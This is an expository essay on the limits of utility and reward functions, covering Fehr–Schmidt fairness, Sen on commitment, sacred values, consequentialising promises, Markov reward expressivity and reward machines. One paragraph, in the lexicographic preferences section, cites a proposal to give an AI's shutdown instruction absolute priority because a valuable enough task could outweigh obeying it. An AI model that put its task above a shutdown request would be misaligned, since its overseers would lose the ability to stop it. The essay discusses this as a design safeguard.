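She refuses $2 and accepts $3. Refusing $2 costs her money, but it maximises her utility. In general, she refuses any share below a/(1 + 2a), which is a quarter of the money when a is 0.5. This threshold stays below a half however large a is, so if people refused equal splits, that would be evidence against the theory.

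The same function also predicts behaviour that looks selfish. Alvin Roth and colleagues had nine proposers compete to offer a single responder a share of a sum of money, and the responder could accept only the highest offer. In all four countries where they ran the experiment, the responder was getting the whole sum after five or six rounds. Fehr and Schmidt prove that their function predicts this outcome whatever the players' weights. No single proposer can prevent an unequal result, so even one who hates inequality gains by outbidding the others. The same formula therefore accounts for generous offers in one game and ruthless competition in another, which makes it much more informative than the utility function that made a twitching robot a perfect maximiser.

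The formula describes a group of players fairly well, but it works less well for individuals. When the same people play several games, their behaviour in one game only weakly predicts their behaviour in another. So the weights may not measure a single stable concern in each person.

Responders also care about what the proposer could have done instead. In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (2003), Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher always let proposers keep 8 points and offer 2, but varied the one other offer available. 44% of responders refused the 2 points when the alternative was an equal split, compared with only 9% when the alternative was for the proposer to keep all 10. The formula gives 2 points the same utility in both cases. When the proposer had no alternative, 18% still refused, so some people seem to object to the inequality itself.

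Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that intentions matter, but say they left them out to keep the model simple. To include intentions, a theorist has to treat "2 points from someone who could have split evenly" as a separate outcome, much as the polite guest treats a big apple differently when taking it would leave his host with a small one. In this case, the experiment gives independent evidence that the distinction matters to people.

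### Sympathy and commitment

One responder might refuse $2 because it would upset her to get so much less than the proposer. Another might refuse it because he thinks nobody should accept an unfair division, even though the offer doesn't upset him. An economist who saw only their refusals would write down the same utility function for both.

Sen (1977) argues in *Rational Fools* that economists lose something important by treating sympathy and commitment alike. Sympathy is concern for others that affects a person's own welfare. Commitment leads her to choose something she believes will leave her worse off than another option she has. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), a blog post about the paper, quotes his example of torture. Someone who acts to stop torture because the thought of it makes her sick acts from sympathy, while someone who feels no worse for knowing about it, but thinks it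 wrong and is ready to do something, acts from commitment. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, list a third motive in Sen's scheme, narrow self-interest, where a person's welfare depends only on the goods she enjoys herself.

A pill that removed all distress about torture would show how the two people differ. The first might as well take it if she only wants to stop feeling sick, but it would be no use to the second, who wants the torture to stop.

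Sen also tells a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and is indignant when he takes the large apple. The second asks which one the first would have taken. "The small one", says the first, and the second points out that this is the one he got. Sen comments that if the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because the other's enjoyment pleased him, he lost nothing. His anger suggests that he would have taken it out of politeness and expected politeness in return.

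Sen accepts that a utility function can represent committed people. He says that anyone who chooses consistently, from a "single-minded egoist" to a "raving altruist", will appear to maximise utility. He objects to treating that utility as a measure of the person's welfare. Suppose a man gives $100 to a campaign against torture. If he gives from commitment, his willingness to pay does not show that the campaign makes him $100 better off, so an economist evaluating a policy would be wrong to count it as a $100 benefit to him.

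Philosophers still disagree about whether commitment is just one more influence on preferences. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), Daniel Hausman argues that it is. He thinks a person's preferences already take her duties into account, so he would agree with economists that Bonnie preferred to stay home and babysit. On this view, a person who acts out of commitment may well act against her own interests, but she is still doing what she prefers.

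Sen later gave an example meant to resist this treatment. You are sitting by the window on a sunny flight, and the passenger next to you asks you to pull down the blind so he can play a computer game. You want the sun and think the game is a waste of his time, but you pull down the blind. Sen says you are following a rule about letting other people pursue their goals, rather than adopting the passenger's goal or pursuing one of your own.

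Philip Pettit, in *Construing Sen on Commitment* (2005), distinguishes two claims that Sen's readers may confuse. The first is that commitments change a person's goals, so that she wants things that neither self-interest nor sympathy would make her want. Decision theory can easily accommodate this. The second is that a committed person can set her own goals aside and act on someone else's. Pettit finds this hard to believe, because a person who does something deliberately seems to have some goal in doing it, even if it is only to be considerate.

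The argument about the blind is partly about what "preference" means. In Hausman's sense, you preferred to pull it down, and a utility function can give "blind down, as my neighbour asked" a higher number than "blind up, after refusing him". But Sen is right that this function doesn't show whether you are better off. It also leaves out what a person thinks of her own preferences. *Rational Fools* proposes replacing a single ranking with a structure that includes meta-rankings, which are rankings of possible rankings. Someone might choose steak over lentils every night and still wish she liked vegetarian food more. A function fitted to her dinners would record only her choice of steak. One could add her tastes to the outcomes and ask whether she would change them if she could, but her dinners don't provide evidence of that.

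### Acts that matter for their own sake

Long before Sen, the sociologist Max Weber distinguished action aimed at results from value-rational action. In *Economy and Society*, he describes value-rational action as coming from a conscious belief that some ethical, religious or other behaviour is valuable for its own sake, "independently of its prospects of success". For example, a prisoner might refuse to sign a false confession even though he knows his guards will forge his signature. His refusal will not change what happens to anyone. Weber thought that the more unconditionally someone serves such a value, the less he considers consequences, and the more irrational he looks to someone who judges actions by their results.

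The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem can accommodate the prisoner because it doesn't require an outcome to come after the act. Whether he signed can be part of the outcome itself. A utility function that gives a much higher number to the outcome in which he did not sign represents his preferences, even though refusing has no chance of helping him. Expected utility theory is therefore not restricted to action aimed at results in Weber's sense, although people often introduce it with examples of that kind.

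Robert Nozick suggested in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993) that people may care so much about an act that changes nothing because it can stand for something else and take on some of its value. The prisoner's refusal may stand for his loyalty to the friends named in the confession, even though it will not save them. A man on a diet may refuse one harmless biscuit because it stands for all the biscuits he would otherwise eat. Nozick called this symbolic utility and proposed that people weigh it alongside the expected utility of an act's effects and the value of what the act is evidence for.

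Nozick kept symbolic utility separate because he doubted that it follows the arithmetic of expected value. Suppose the prisoner can toss a coin and sign only if it lands heads. That gives him an even chance of not signing, but it hardly seems half as loyal as refusing, and it may be no more loyal than signing. A theorist can keep the arithmetic by counting "he left it to a coin" as a further outcome, as defenders of expected utility did with regret in the Allais choices. The idea of symbolic utility also risks being empty, because almost any act could stand for almost anything. It helps to explain the prisoner's choice only if we have other evidence of what signing means to him, such as how he talks about people who signed.

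### Values that always come first

The prisoner might sign if the guards offered to free a hundred people, but some people say nothing would ever persuade them to break a promise or betray a friend. Economists model such absolute priorities with lexicographic preferences, named after the order of words in a dictionary. Any word that begins with A comes before any word that begins with B, and later letters matter only when the earlier ones are the same. Suppose no amount of money would persuade Ruth to break a promise, but she prefers more money to less when the promise is equally safe. The promise is like the first letter and money is like the second.

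If there are only finitely many outcomes, a utility function can always represent a ranking like this, because one can simply number the outcomes from worst to best. Suppose the money comes in whole dollars from 0 to 100. Then

u = 101 × (1 if she keeps the promise, 0 if not) + dollars

gives 101 to keeping the promise for nothing and only 100 to breaking it for the largest sum available.

A ranking may have no utility function when the more important value also comes in degrees. Suppose a community prefers any extra holy land, however little, to any amount of money, and that both land and money can vary continuously. In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu used preferences of this form to show that some complete and transitive rankings have no utility function. For every amount of land, the function would have to give a higher number to having that land and a dollar than to having the same land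 without the dollar, which leaves a gap between the two numbers. The gaps for different amounts of land cannot overlap, because slightly more land beats any sum of money. Every gap contains at least one fraction, so each amount of land would need a different fraction. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so there are not enough fractions for every amount of land to have its own.

Risk creates a more practical problem than this one, since nobody measures land with infinite precision. It affects Ruth even though her promise can only be kept or broken. She prefers A, keeping the promise and getting $100, to B, keeping it and getting nothing, and she prefers B to C, breaking it and getting $100. The theorem's continuity condition requires some lottery over A and C to be exactly as good to her as B. But she prefers B to any lottery with a chance of C, and a lottery with no chance of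 C is just A, which she prefers to B. Her preferences therefore violate continuity.

The function with 101 in it therefore misrepresents her when she faces a gamble. It treats a 1% chance of breaking the promise as a loss of 1.01, so it predicts that she would accept that chance for $2. Replacing 101 with a larger number only raises the price. To represent her properly, we need two numbers for each option: the probability that she keeps the promise, and the expected utility of the money, which matters only when the probabilities are equal. In the same year as Debreu's result, Melvin Hausner showed that ordered lists of expected utilities can represent agents who satisfy the theorem's other conditions but not continuity.

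The two numbers describe Ruth consistently, but acting on them would make her life very strange. If she has promised to meet a friend tomorrow, driving to the shops today slightly raises the chance that an accident will stop her. No money or pleasure can make up for that, so she should stay at home. Almost any two actions will differ at least slightly in how they affect her promises, so she would hardly ever choose on any other basis. If she decided to ignore any risk below 1%, she could take a hundred separate risks of 0.9% and have about a 60% chance of breaking at least one promise.

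Very few people live as Ruth would have to. Most people who call a promise absolute probably mean that they will not deliberately break it, not that they will do everything possible to reduce the chance of failing to keep it. Their rule is about what they do on purpose, so a list of outcomes and probabilities can include it only if the list also records what they intend.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, propose giving machines a priority of this kind. They consider an AI system that should shut down when told to but otherwise be good at its job. If disobeying the instruction carries only a finite penalty, a valuable enough task could outweigh it. They therefore give the instruction lexical priority over the task, so that no task can outweigh it, and make the preference for shutting down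 depend on whether a person has asked for it. But if the designers applied this priority to every small probability of disobeying, the system could become useless at its job, as Ruth is at shopping.

### What people do when others offer them money

Psychologists have tested whether people who say they would not trade a value for any benefit treat it that way. Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca call such values "protected" in *Protected Values* (1997). They asked people whether actions such as destroying natural forests, and so driving species extinct, would be acceptable if the benefits were great enough. People who said that no benefit could justify an action also tended to say that doing it on a small scale was as bad as doing it on a large one.

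Lexicographic preferences do not predict this. Someone who puts the survival of species above everything else should be much more troubled by losing a hundred species than by losing one. The answers fit a rule against taking part in destruction better than they fit an extremely strong desire for species to survive.

Ilana Ritov and Baron found more evidence for this in *Protected Values and Omission Bias* (1999). In one scenario, a dam threatens twenty species of fish, and opening it would save them but kill off some species downstream. People with a protected value about extinction were less willing than others to open the dam, even when fewer species would die out as a result. If they had simply cared more about species, they should have been more willing.

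In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied how people react when someone else considers such a trade. Some participants read about a hospital administrator who could either pay for a liver transplant that a five-year-old boy needed to survive or save the hospital $1 million. Others read a version in which he had to choose between two dying boys. The researchers also varied whether he decided quickly or after long thought. Participants thought better of him for taking his time when he was choosing between two boys, but worse of him for it when he was choosing between a boy and money, even if he saved the boy in the end. A utility function for these participants has to include how someone reaches a decision as well as the outcome.

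In some disputes, offering money makes a deal less acceptable. Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues tested this with 601 Israeli settlers, and with Palestinian refugees and students, in *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007). Of the settlers, 46% said it was never permissible for the Jewish people to give up part of the Land of Israel, however great the benefit. Participants then judged imaginary peace deals. Some deals only required their side to give up something it held sacred, some also offered a material benefit such as money, and others also required the opposing side to give up something it held sacred. Among people who held the issue sacred, the material benefit increased violent opposition to the deal, and the other side's sacrifice reduced it.

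If the outcomes are just land and money, no utility function that rises with money can fit the settlers' answers. Ruth would be no more willing to break her promise for $100 than for $10, but she would have no reason to be angrier at the larger offer. The settlers' answers make sense if the money insults them by turning a painful concession into a sale. A theorist can include that insult in the outcome, which leads to a new prediction that an equally valuable concession will work better if it doesn't look like a payment.

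These refusals are also less rigid than they sound. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Baron and Sarah Leshner found that people who had ruled out any trade would often accept one when the harm was unlikely enough or small enough compared with the benefit. Many also withdrew their absolute statements when asked to think of counterexamples. People may say "never" because they can't think of a good enough reason at the time. They also lose nothing by saying it in a survey, and refusing to name a price can be a useful bargaining position, just as a visible temper protected Jones's briefcase.

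In the peace-deal experiment, though, people were somewhat flexible about the sacred value when offered recognition, but not when offered money. This is hard to reconcile with either a single scale on which a large enough payment makes up for anything or an absolute priority that nothing could affect. Since most of these studies used imaginary decisions, they are better evidence of how people think about sacred values than of what they would finally accept.

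### Turning a rule into a ranking

People who would let twenty species die out rather than kill off a few themselves are following a rule about their own actions. Moral philosophers have a method, called consequentialising, for turning such rules into rankings of outcomes. They developed it to defend consequentialism, the view that an action is right if and only if no available alternative has a better outcome. *Consequentialize This* (Brown, 2011) quotes James Dreier's recipe, which is to take whatever features of an action a moral theory considers relevant and build them into the consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, then "a promise has been broken" becomes a bad consequence. If the ban is absolute, this consequence gets lexical priority over all the others.

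That is not quite enough for someone who refuses to break one promise to prevent two other people from breaking theirs, like Abe in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*. If Abe's utility function counts broken promises, keeping his own gives −2 and breaking it gives −1, so he should break it. Making each broken promise a thousand times worse only changes this to −2,000 and −1,000. Giving promises lexical priority doesn't help either, since promises are broken whichever he chooses.

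The function has to distinguish Abe's promises from everybody else's:

U = −w × (promises Abe breaks) − (promises others break).

Keeping his promise still gives Abe −5, but breaking it now gives −w, so he keeps it as long as w is greater than 5. If he would keep it no matter how many others broke theirs, his own promises need lexical priority over theirs. A bystander has no reason to share this ranking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is because Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, but none for making sure that other people keep theirs.

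*Consequentializing and Its Consequences* points out that the method may need values that depend on the time as well as the person. Suppose Abe could prevent himself from breaking five promises next year by breaking one today. Under the function above, he should break it, since −w is better than −5w. If he still refuses, the function must give special weight to what he does now. But next year "now" will mean something else, so he will need a new function, and he may then wish he had broken today's promise. No single utility function can represent him throughout, though a series of them can. Reward functions, which add up numbers over time, face a similar difficulty.

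According to *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, an absolute ban on lying becomes, roughly, a requirement that each agent assign infinite disvalue to her own lies. Taken literally, this makes a 1% chance of lying exactly as bad as a 99% chance, since both have an expected value of minus infinity. Giving the ban lexical priority instead ranks the 1% chance higher, but it brings back all of Ruth's problems.

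Some philosophers think every moral theory can go through this process. Brown argues that some can't, even if consequentialists can call anything they like good. He breaks consequentialism into three conditions (agent neutrality, no moral dilemmas and dominance) and shows that some familiar moral theories violate them.

Agent neutrality requires everyone to rank outcomes the same way, so it excludes Abe's ranking. This limit matters to a consequentialist who wants all of us to promote one shared good, but not to a decision theorist, because the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't require two people to share a utility function.

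Ruling out moral dilemmas does more to limit what a utility function can express. Suppose Abe has promised to be in two places at once and believes it would be wrong to break either promise. Among a finite number of options, at least one always has the highest utility, and choosing it counts as right. The function can represent Abe's choice, but not his belief that he did wrong whichever promise he kept.

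Dominance, roughly, requires verdicts in different situations to fit a single ranking. Joe Horton's *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017) describes a case where this is difficult. Two children are about to be crushed by a collapsing building, and you can save them only by letting it crush your arms. If you could save only one child, most people would say you may either do so or do nothing, so the two outcomes should be ranked equally. But if you could save both with the same sacrifice, it seems wrong to save just one, although you may still do nothing. Saving one child now ranks below doing nothing. We can avoid the contradiction by distinguishing "saved one" from "saved one and left the other to die for no reason". But this redescribes outcomes according to what else was available, which again raises Broome's question about which redescriptions to allow.

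*The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) goes further than Brown and argues that the method fails even for Kantian ethics and Aristotle's virtue ethics. On its account, a successful translation must reproduce the original theory's verdicts about what to do and also be a substantive version of consequentialism. A decision theorist only needs a function that reproduces an agent's preferences.

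### Does the ranking explain the rule?

If someone asks Abe why he kept his promise, he will probably say that he had given his word, not that he ranks the outcomes in which he breaks it lower. Critics of consequentialising complain that the translated theory gives the right verdicts for the wrong reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of two theories with the same verdicts but different reasons. According to one, we should maximise happiness because God wills it, and according to the other, because the happiest outcomes are best. Both theories classify the same actions as right, but they differ on what makes those actions right.

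Brown accepts that his version of consequentialism explains nothing. It claims only that the right actions are always the ones that maximise the good, not that maximising the good makes them right. He compares making a consequentialist copy of a theory to being hired to paint a red house blue and instead building a blue replica next to it, which leaves the original red. Brown says that consequentialists can avoid this problem by defining "the good" as whatever we ought to maximise, so that the original theory already implies the consequentialist version. Economists did something similar when they redefined "utility". In both cases, the definition makes the representation easier to get but less useful as an explanation.

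Muñoz (2020) argues in *The Rejection of Consequentializing* that the method also destroys what made consequentialism attractive. Its appeal comes from a view of action on which only outcomes matter, so there is no deep difference between killing people and letting them die. A consequentialist who writes that difference into the outcomes has given up the view that made her theory compelling. This is a serious objection for someone who became a consequentialist because she wanted the world to go as well as possible. It does less damage to expected utility theory, because the main argument for that theory is about consistent preferences, and Abe's preferences at any one time can be consistent.

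The missing explanation can still affect predictions. Suppose Abe promised to help a friend move house on Saturday, and on Friday the friend says he has found someone else and Abe needn't come. If Abe keeps promises because people rely on them, he will feel free to stay at home. If he thinks of a promise as a vow that his friend can't release him from, he may turn up anyway. A utility function based on all his earlier choices might assign a very high utility to keeping promises, but if nobody had released him from one before, it would not show whether staying at home counts as breaking his promise.

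## What can a reward function express, and what does it leave out?

A utility function can account for Abe's promises because it can depend on anything in his history. Engineers who train AI systems seldom use functions this general. In reinforcement learning, a program receives a number called a reward after each action and learns to make the total as large as possible. Many small rewards are easier to learn from than a single score for a whole history, but some sets of preferences can't be expressed as a sum of rewards.

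In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton suggested the reward hypothesis, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. The AI pioneer John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that if both men were right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

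The hypothesis does not specify what the reward at each step may depend on. Engineers normally use a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state of the world and the agent's action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives some reasons for this practice. A Markov reward measures immediate worth, such as the cost of buying a solar panel, and there are far too many possible histories for an agent to learn a separate reward for each.

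### A promise that leaves no trace

Suppose a household robot sometimes promises Ada in the morning that it will bring her medicine at noon. If it has promised, it should bring the medicine. Otherwise, Ada will fetch it herself, and the robot should recharge. At noon the robot is in the hall with a half-empty battery, and the hall looks the same whether or not it made the promise.

Write r(promise) and r(silence) for the possible rewards in the morning, and r(bring) and r(recharge) for those at noon. On a day with a promise, the designer wants

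r(promise) + r(bring) > r(promise) + r(recharge),

and on a day without one,

r(silence) + r(recharge) > r(silence) + r(bring).

The morning's reward is on both sides of each line, so it cancels out. The first line then requires r(bring) to be larger than r(recharge), and the second requires the opposite. Changing the reward for promising would only make the robot promise more or less often.

The contradiction disappears if the state records whether a promise is outstanding. There are now two noon states, and each can have its own rewards:

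| State at noon | Bring medicine | Recharge |
|---|---|---|
| In the hall, promise outstanding | 1 | 0 |
| In the hall, no promise | 0 | 1 |

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use promise-keeping as an example of a preference that a reward function can't easily express unless the designer chooses the features of the state carefully. We similarly made Maurice's holiday preferences consistent by splitting staying at home into two outcomes. But the designer has to choose these features before the robot starts learning, so she has to know in advance that promises matter.

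### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

Abel and colleagues imagine that Alice is designing a reward function for a learning agent called Bob. She might describe the task she has in mind in three ways:

- She can list the policies she would accept.
- She can rank policies, for example as great, good or to be avoided.
- She can rank histories of a fixed length, for example by preferring those in which Bob reaches the goal safely in under thirty steps.

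Abel and colleagues prove that, for each kind of description, there are tasks that no Markov reward captures. In one example, Bob can take action 1 or action 2 in each of two states, left and right. Alice wants him to take different actions in the two states, but she doesn't care which action he takes in which state.

Suppose Bob moves back and forth between the states whatever he does. Let L₁ and L₂ be the rewards for the two actions on the left, and R₁ and R₂ the rewards on the right. In each round, the policies earn:

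- acceptable: L₁ + R₂ or L₂ + R₁
- unacceptable: L₁ + R₁ or L₂ + R₂

The two acceptable totals add up to L₁ + L₂ + R₁ + R₂, and so do the two unacceptable ones. Both pairs of policies therefore earn the same on average, so the acceptable policies can't both earn more than both unacceptable ones. This happens because Alice's opinion of an action on the left depends on what Bob does on the right, but the reward for that action can't depend on what he does there. The same problem arises if she wants Bob to walk across a grid in any direction he likes without turning.

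A reward function can sometimes express most of what Alice wants. Suppose she accepts every policy except taking action 2 in both states. She can't make the three acceptable policies equally good without making the fourth just as good. But if action 1 earns 1 and action 2 earns 0, the acceptable policies earn 2, 1 and 1, and the unacceptable one earns 0. Bob will then favour the policy that earns 2 over the other two acceptable ones, though Alice may not mind.

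A reward also can't distinguish between policies that differ only in a state Bob never reaches. Bowling and colleagues assume that goals concern what actually happens, so they don't count this against the reward hypothesis. But people also care about what others would have done. Someone may prefer a friend who wouldn't betray her under threat to one who would, even if neither friend is ever threatened. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, find that a single Markov reward can't express most "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. They find the same for most tasks that involve several objectives or an attitude to risk.

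Tasks that no reward function can express are fairly common, at least in small artificial worlds. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, mostly for worlds with four states and three actions, and nearly always found some sets that no reward function captured. The share of sets that could be captured fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. But the designer has to know which environment the agent will work in, because a task may be expressible in each of two environments even though no single reward function works in both.

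If Alice wants only one particular policy that depends only on the current state, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest simply giving Bob +1 whenever he does what the policy prescribes and −1 whenever he doesn't. This works only for a policy that Alice already knows, as with the utility function that made the twitching robot a perfect maximiser.

### A fifth condition

Bowling and colleagues start from preferences over histories, and over lotteries between histories, instead of from policies. If these preferences meet the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and so have a utility function u, anyone can turn u into rewards by paying the agent for each change in utility:

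reward for step t after history h = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

If the utility of a history starts at 0 and goes to 3, then 2, then 7, each reward is the change in utility, so the rewards are 3, −1 and 5, which add up to 7. In this sense, the reward hypothesis holds for anyone who meets the four conditions. But this reward can depend on everything that has happened so far, so computing it may require a complete memory of the past.

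To guarantee a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, which concerns what happens when the same step comes before two different futures. Suppose a day at the beach is worth 10 to someone and a day at the office is worth 2, and she may have to queue for a bus first. The queue can have a value of its own. It can also shrink the difference between the two days by a factor γ, which is between 0 and 1:

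u(queue, then beach) − u(queue, then office) = γ × (u(beach) − u(office)).

The factor can depend on the step, but it must be the same for every pair of futures that might follow that step. With γ = 0.9, the difference shrinks from 8 to 7.2, perhaps because she cares a little less about things that come later. With γ = 1, the difference stays at 8, and she has to be indifferent between these two coin tosses:

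- Heads, she queues and then goes to the beach. Tails, she goes to the office without queueing.
- Heads, she goes to the beach without queueing. Tails, she queues and then goes to the office.

Both give her an even chance of each kind of day and an even chance of a queue, so the condition requires her not to care which kind of day the queue delays.

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if some Markov reward r and factor γ represent them through

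u(step, then the rest) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(the rest).

This interpretation of Sutton's hypothesis assumes that goals are preferences over finite histories, and that one policy is at least as good as another if, from some point on, the histories it produces are always at least as good as the other's.

The preferences of Ada's robot violate the fifth condition. Without a promise, bringing the medicine is worse than recharging, but after a promise it is better. Multiplying a negative difference by a factor between 0 and 1 cannot make it positive. Bob's two-state task fails for the same reason, because his action on the left reverses which action is better on the right.

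The theorem also excludes anyone who violates one of the original four conditions, such as Nora, who can't rank teaching against the orchestra, or Ruth, who puts her promises before any amount of money. Bowling and colleagues reply to the evidence of inconsistent human choices by distinguishing people's goals from what they do in pursuit of them. That distinction is fair, but the theorem assumes the goals are consistent and doesn't show that they are. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that designers who write down a Markov reward function are forcing the goal to fit all five conditions, and should ask whether it really does.

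### When earlier events change the stakes

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that an agent's utility may not be a plain sum of rewards, even if earlier events don't affect how the agent ranks its possible futures. Each step may need two numbers, a reward and a multiplier on everything that comes after it.

For example, suppose bad news before a concert halves a woman's enjoyment of the evening, so a better seat is worth 4 to her after good news and 2 after bad news. She prefers the better seat whatever the news. But suppose that before she hears the news, a friend offers to upgrade her seat in only one of the two cases and lets her choose which. If good and bad news are equally likely, she will choose the upgrade for the case where the news is good. If her utility were a plain sum of rewards, the upgrade would add the same amount in either case and she would be indifferent.

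The factor γ in the fifth condition is a multiplier of this kind, but it can't be larger than 1. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh allow any positive multiplier, so their version can also represent an event that makes everything afterwards matter more, as the birth of a child might.

### Giving the agent a memory

The simplest repair is to put more of the past into the state, as we did with Ada's promise. For instance, recording what Bob did in the first state would let Alice reward him for doing something different in the second. Recording the past can also help a reward function express an aversion to risk. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses whether to take 0 or 1. If it dislikes variation enough, it chooses the number it didn't receive, so its total is always 1. No Markov reward makes this the only optimal policy unless the state records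 the first number.

But each yes-or-no fact that the designer adds to memory doubles the number of states, so keeping track of twenty possible promises multiplies that number by about a million.

In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020) propose a more compact form of memory called a reward machine. It has a small number of internal states and moves between them when certain events happen. Its current state determines which rewards apply. *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of delivering mail to an office. In the first state, the agent earns nothing. Picking up the mail moves the machine into the second state, where delivering the mail earns a reward.

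Ada's robot also needs two states:

- No promise: recharging earns 1. If the robot makes a promise, the machine moves to the other state.
- Promise outstanding: bringing the medicine earns 1. If the robot brings it, or Ada says she no longer needs it, the machine moves back.

If the robot includes the machine's state in its own, the reward is Markov again and ordinary learning methods work. The machine also specifies what happens when Ada releases the robot from its promise, but only because the designer decided that a release counts. Abe's earlier choices didn't settle what happens after a release for him.

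A reward machine has finitely many states, so it can't track an unlimited number of promises, though a machine that tracks up to ten would be easy to build. It also needs a way to recognise events. The formal definition in *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) includes a labelling function, which translates the agent's observations into those events. It is easy to detect that a robot is holding the mail, but harder to tell whether it made a promise when it told Ada, "I'll see what I can do." Basic reward machines also can't represent rewards that vary by chance, a limit that *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) removes.

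Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also recommend temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. A rule about promises could look like this:

always (if the robot makes a promise, then eventually it keeps the promise or the other person releases it)

People can read and check such a rule more easily than a table of rewards. But a robot that keeps putting Ada off never definitely breaks the rule, because it might still bring the medicine later. The designer can fix that by setting a deadline. The rule also doesn't settle whether breaking one promise is better than breaking two, so the designer may still have to assign numbers.

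### Several numbers instead of one

Bowling and colleagues give the example of a self-driving taxi that should be safe, punctual and energy-efficient. A designer can use a vector reward, which is a list with a separate number for each goal, instead of combining the goals into one number. They report a 2022 proof by Miura that vector rewards can express strictly more than single-number rewards.

The designer still needs a rule for choosing between lists. If she multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results, she has a single reward again. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that the weights can also change with the circumstances, because the circumstances can be part of the state. So the reward hypothesis can still hold even though people care about several things at once.

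Values that set a minimum are harder to accommodate. Suppose the taxi should earn as much as possible while keeping its expected safety score at 0 or above:

| Plan | Fares | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Drive carefully | 5 | 0 |
| Drive recklessly | 10 | −1 |
| Stay parked | 0 | 1 |

Careful driving is better than reckless driving, because reckless driving falls below the minimum. Suppose the taxi tosses a coin each morning and stays parked if it lands tails. If it drives carefully on the other days, it averages 2.5 in fares and 0.5 for safety. If it drives recklessly, it averages 5 in fares and 0 for safety, which meets the minimum. Reckless driving is now better. This reversal violates the independence condition, so no utility function can represent the rule. More memory wouldn't help, because the rule depends on what might have happened as well as what did.

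Bowling and colleagues use an example with the same structure. The example counts partly against the rule, because a passenger in a recklessly driven taxi is not made safer by the chance that it might have stayed parked. Requiring a minimum level of safety on every journey would prevent this, but if the requirement ruled out even a tiny chance of an accident, the taxi would be paralysed, as Ruth is.

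*Illuminating the Three Dogmas* argues that the needs of living things work like minimums, and cites experiments in which agents with several competing "selves" did better in complex, changing environments than agents with a single reward. This suggests that separate rewards can help an agent learn, but a single reward might still have been able to express the same goal.

### What the numbers omit

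Even if a reward function matches someone's preferences exactly, it doesn't record why she has them. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proposes eliminating reward functions, partly because maximising total reward makes an agent's behaviour hard to interpret. Its example is the video game *The Legend of Zelda*, in which success depends on many variables and on what the player has already done. The paper says there is no known way to break the calculation of future reward into a hierarchy of parts for a problem of that size.

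Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the more general criticism that "preference" is a thin concept, because it says only that one thing ranks above another. People's reasons usually involve thick concepts, such as health, beauty or helpfulness, which describe something as well as praise it. Applying these concepts can take work. Judging whether a research paper is novel means comparing it with what the field already knows, and judging whether an action was helpful means working out what the other person was trying to do.

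They therefore suggest modelling decisions in three stages: evaluate the options by each concept separately, weigh the results against each other, and decide. If Abe has to choose between his promise to help a friend move house and a visit to his mother, the stages might go like this:

1. He evaluates both options. Helping the friend keeps his promise, and visiting would make his mother happy.
2. He weighs these considerations and finds that the promise matters more today. In another case he might not be able to rank the options.
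3. He decides to help his friend.

If the friend no longer needs him, only the first stage has to change. Abe checks whether he is still bound by his promise, finds that he isn't, and visits his mother. A model that includes this check can predict the visit even if nobody has released Abe from a promise before.

The first two stages together amount to a utility function whenever Abe manages to rank all his options. Vector rewards can also serve as a simple version of the model, with each number standing for one evaluation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still want to keep the stages separate because the final ranking doesn't reveal how he reached it. They accept that people often act from habit without going through the stages, and that choices alone may contain too little information to identify the concepts behind them. Their model is a proposal, so it is still unclear how much better it would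 predict what people do.

### Valuing a vaccine because of the flu

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) uses an example to show what a utility function can leave out. Miriam gets vaccinated because she doesn't want to catch the flu. A utility function can assign one number to being vaccinated and another to being free of flu, but it can't represent that she values being vaccinated because she values being free of flu.

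De Font-Reaulx calculates the value of the vaccine from the difference it makes. Suppose having the flu is worth −100 to Miriam and being free of it is worth 0. If she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%, it is worth

(−100 × 0.04) − (−100 × 0.10) = 6.

If she learns that she is already immune, the vaccination is worth nothing to her. Someone who had only written down "vaccinated: 6" would still expect her to get the injection. He would also have no idea what she thought of a new nasal spray that prevents flu, but someone who knew her reason could guess that she would want it. De Font-Reaulx makes this kind of guess about a stranger when he says he is confident that the cousin of French president Emmanuel Macron would not like a scorpion in his bedroom.

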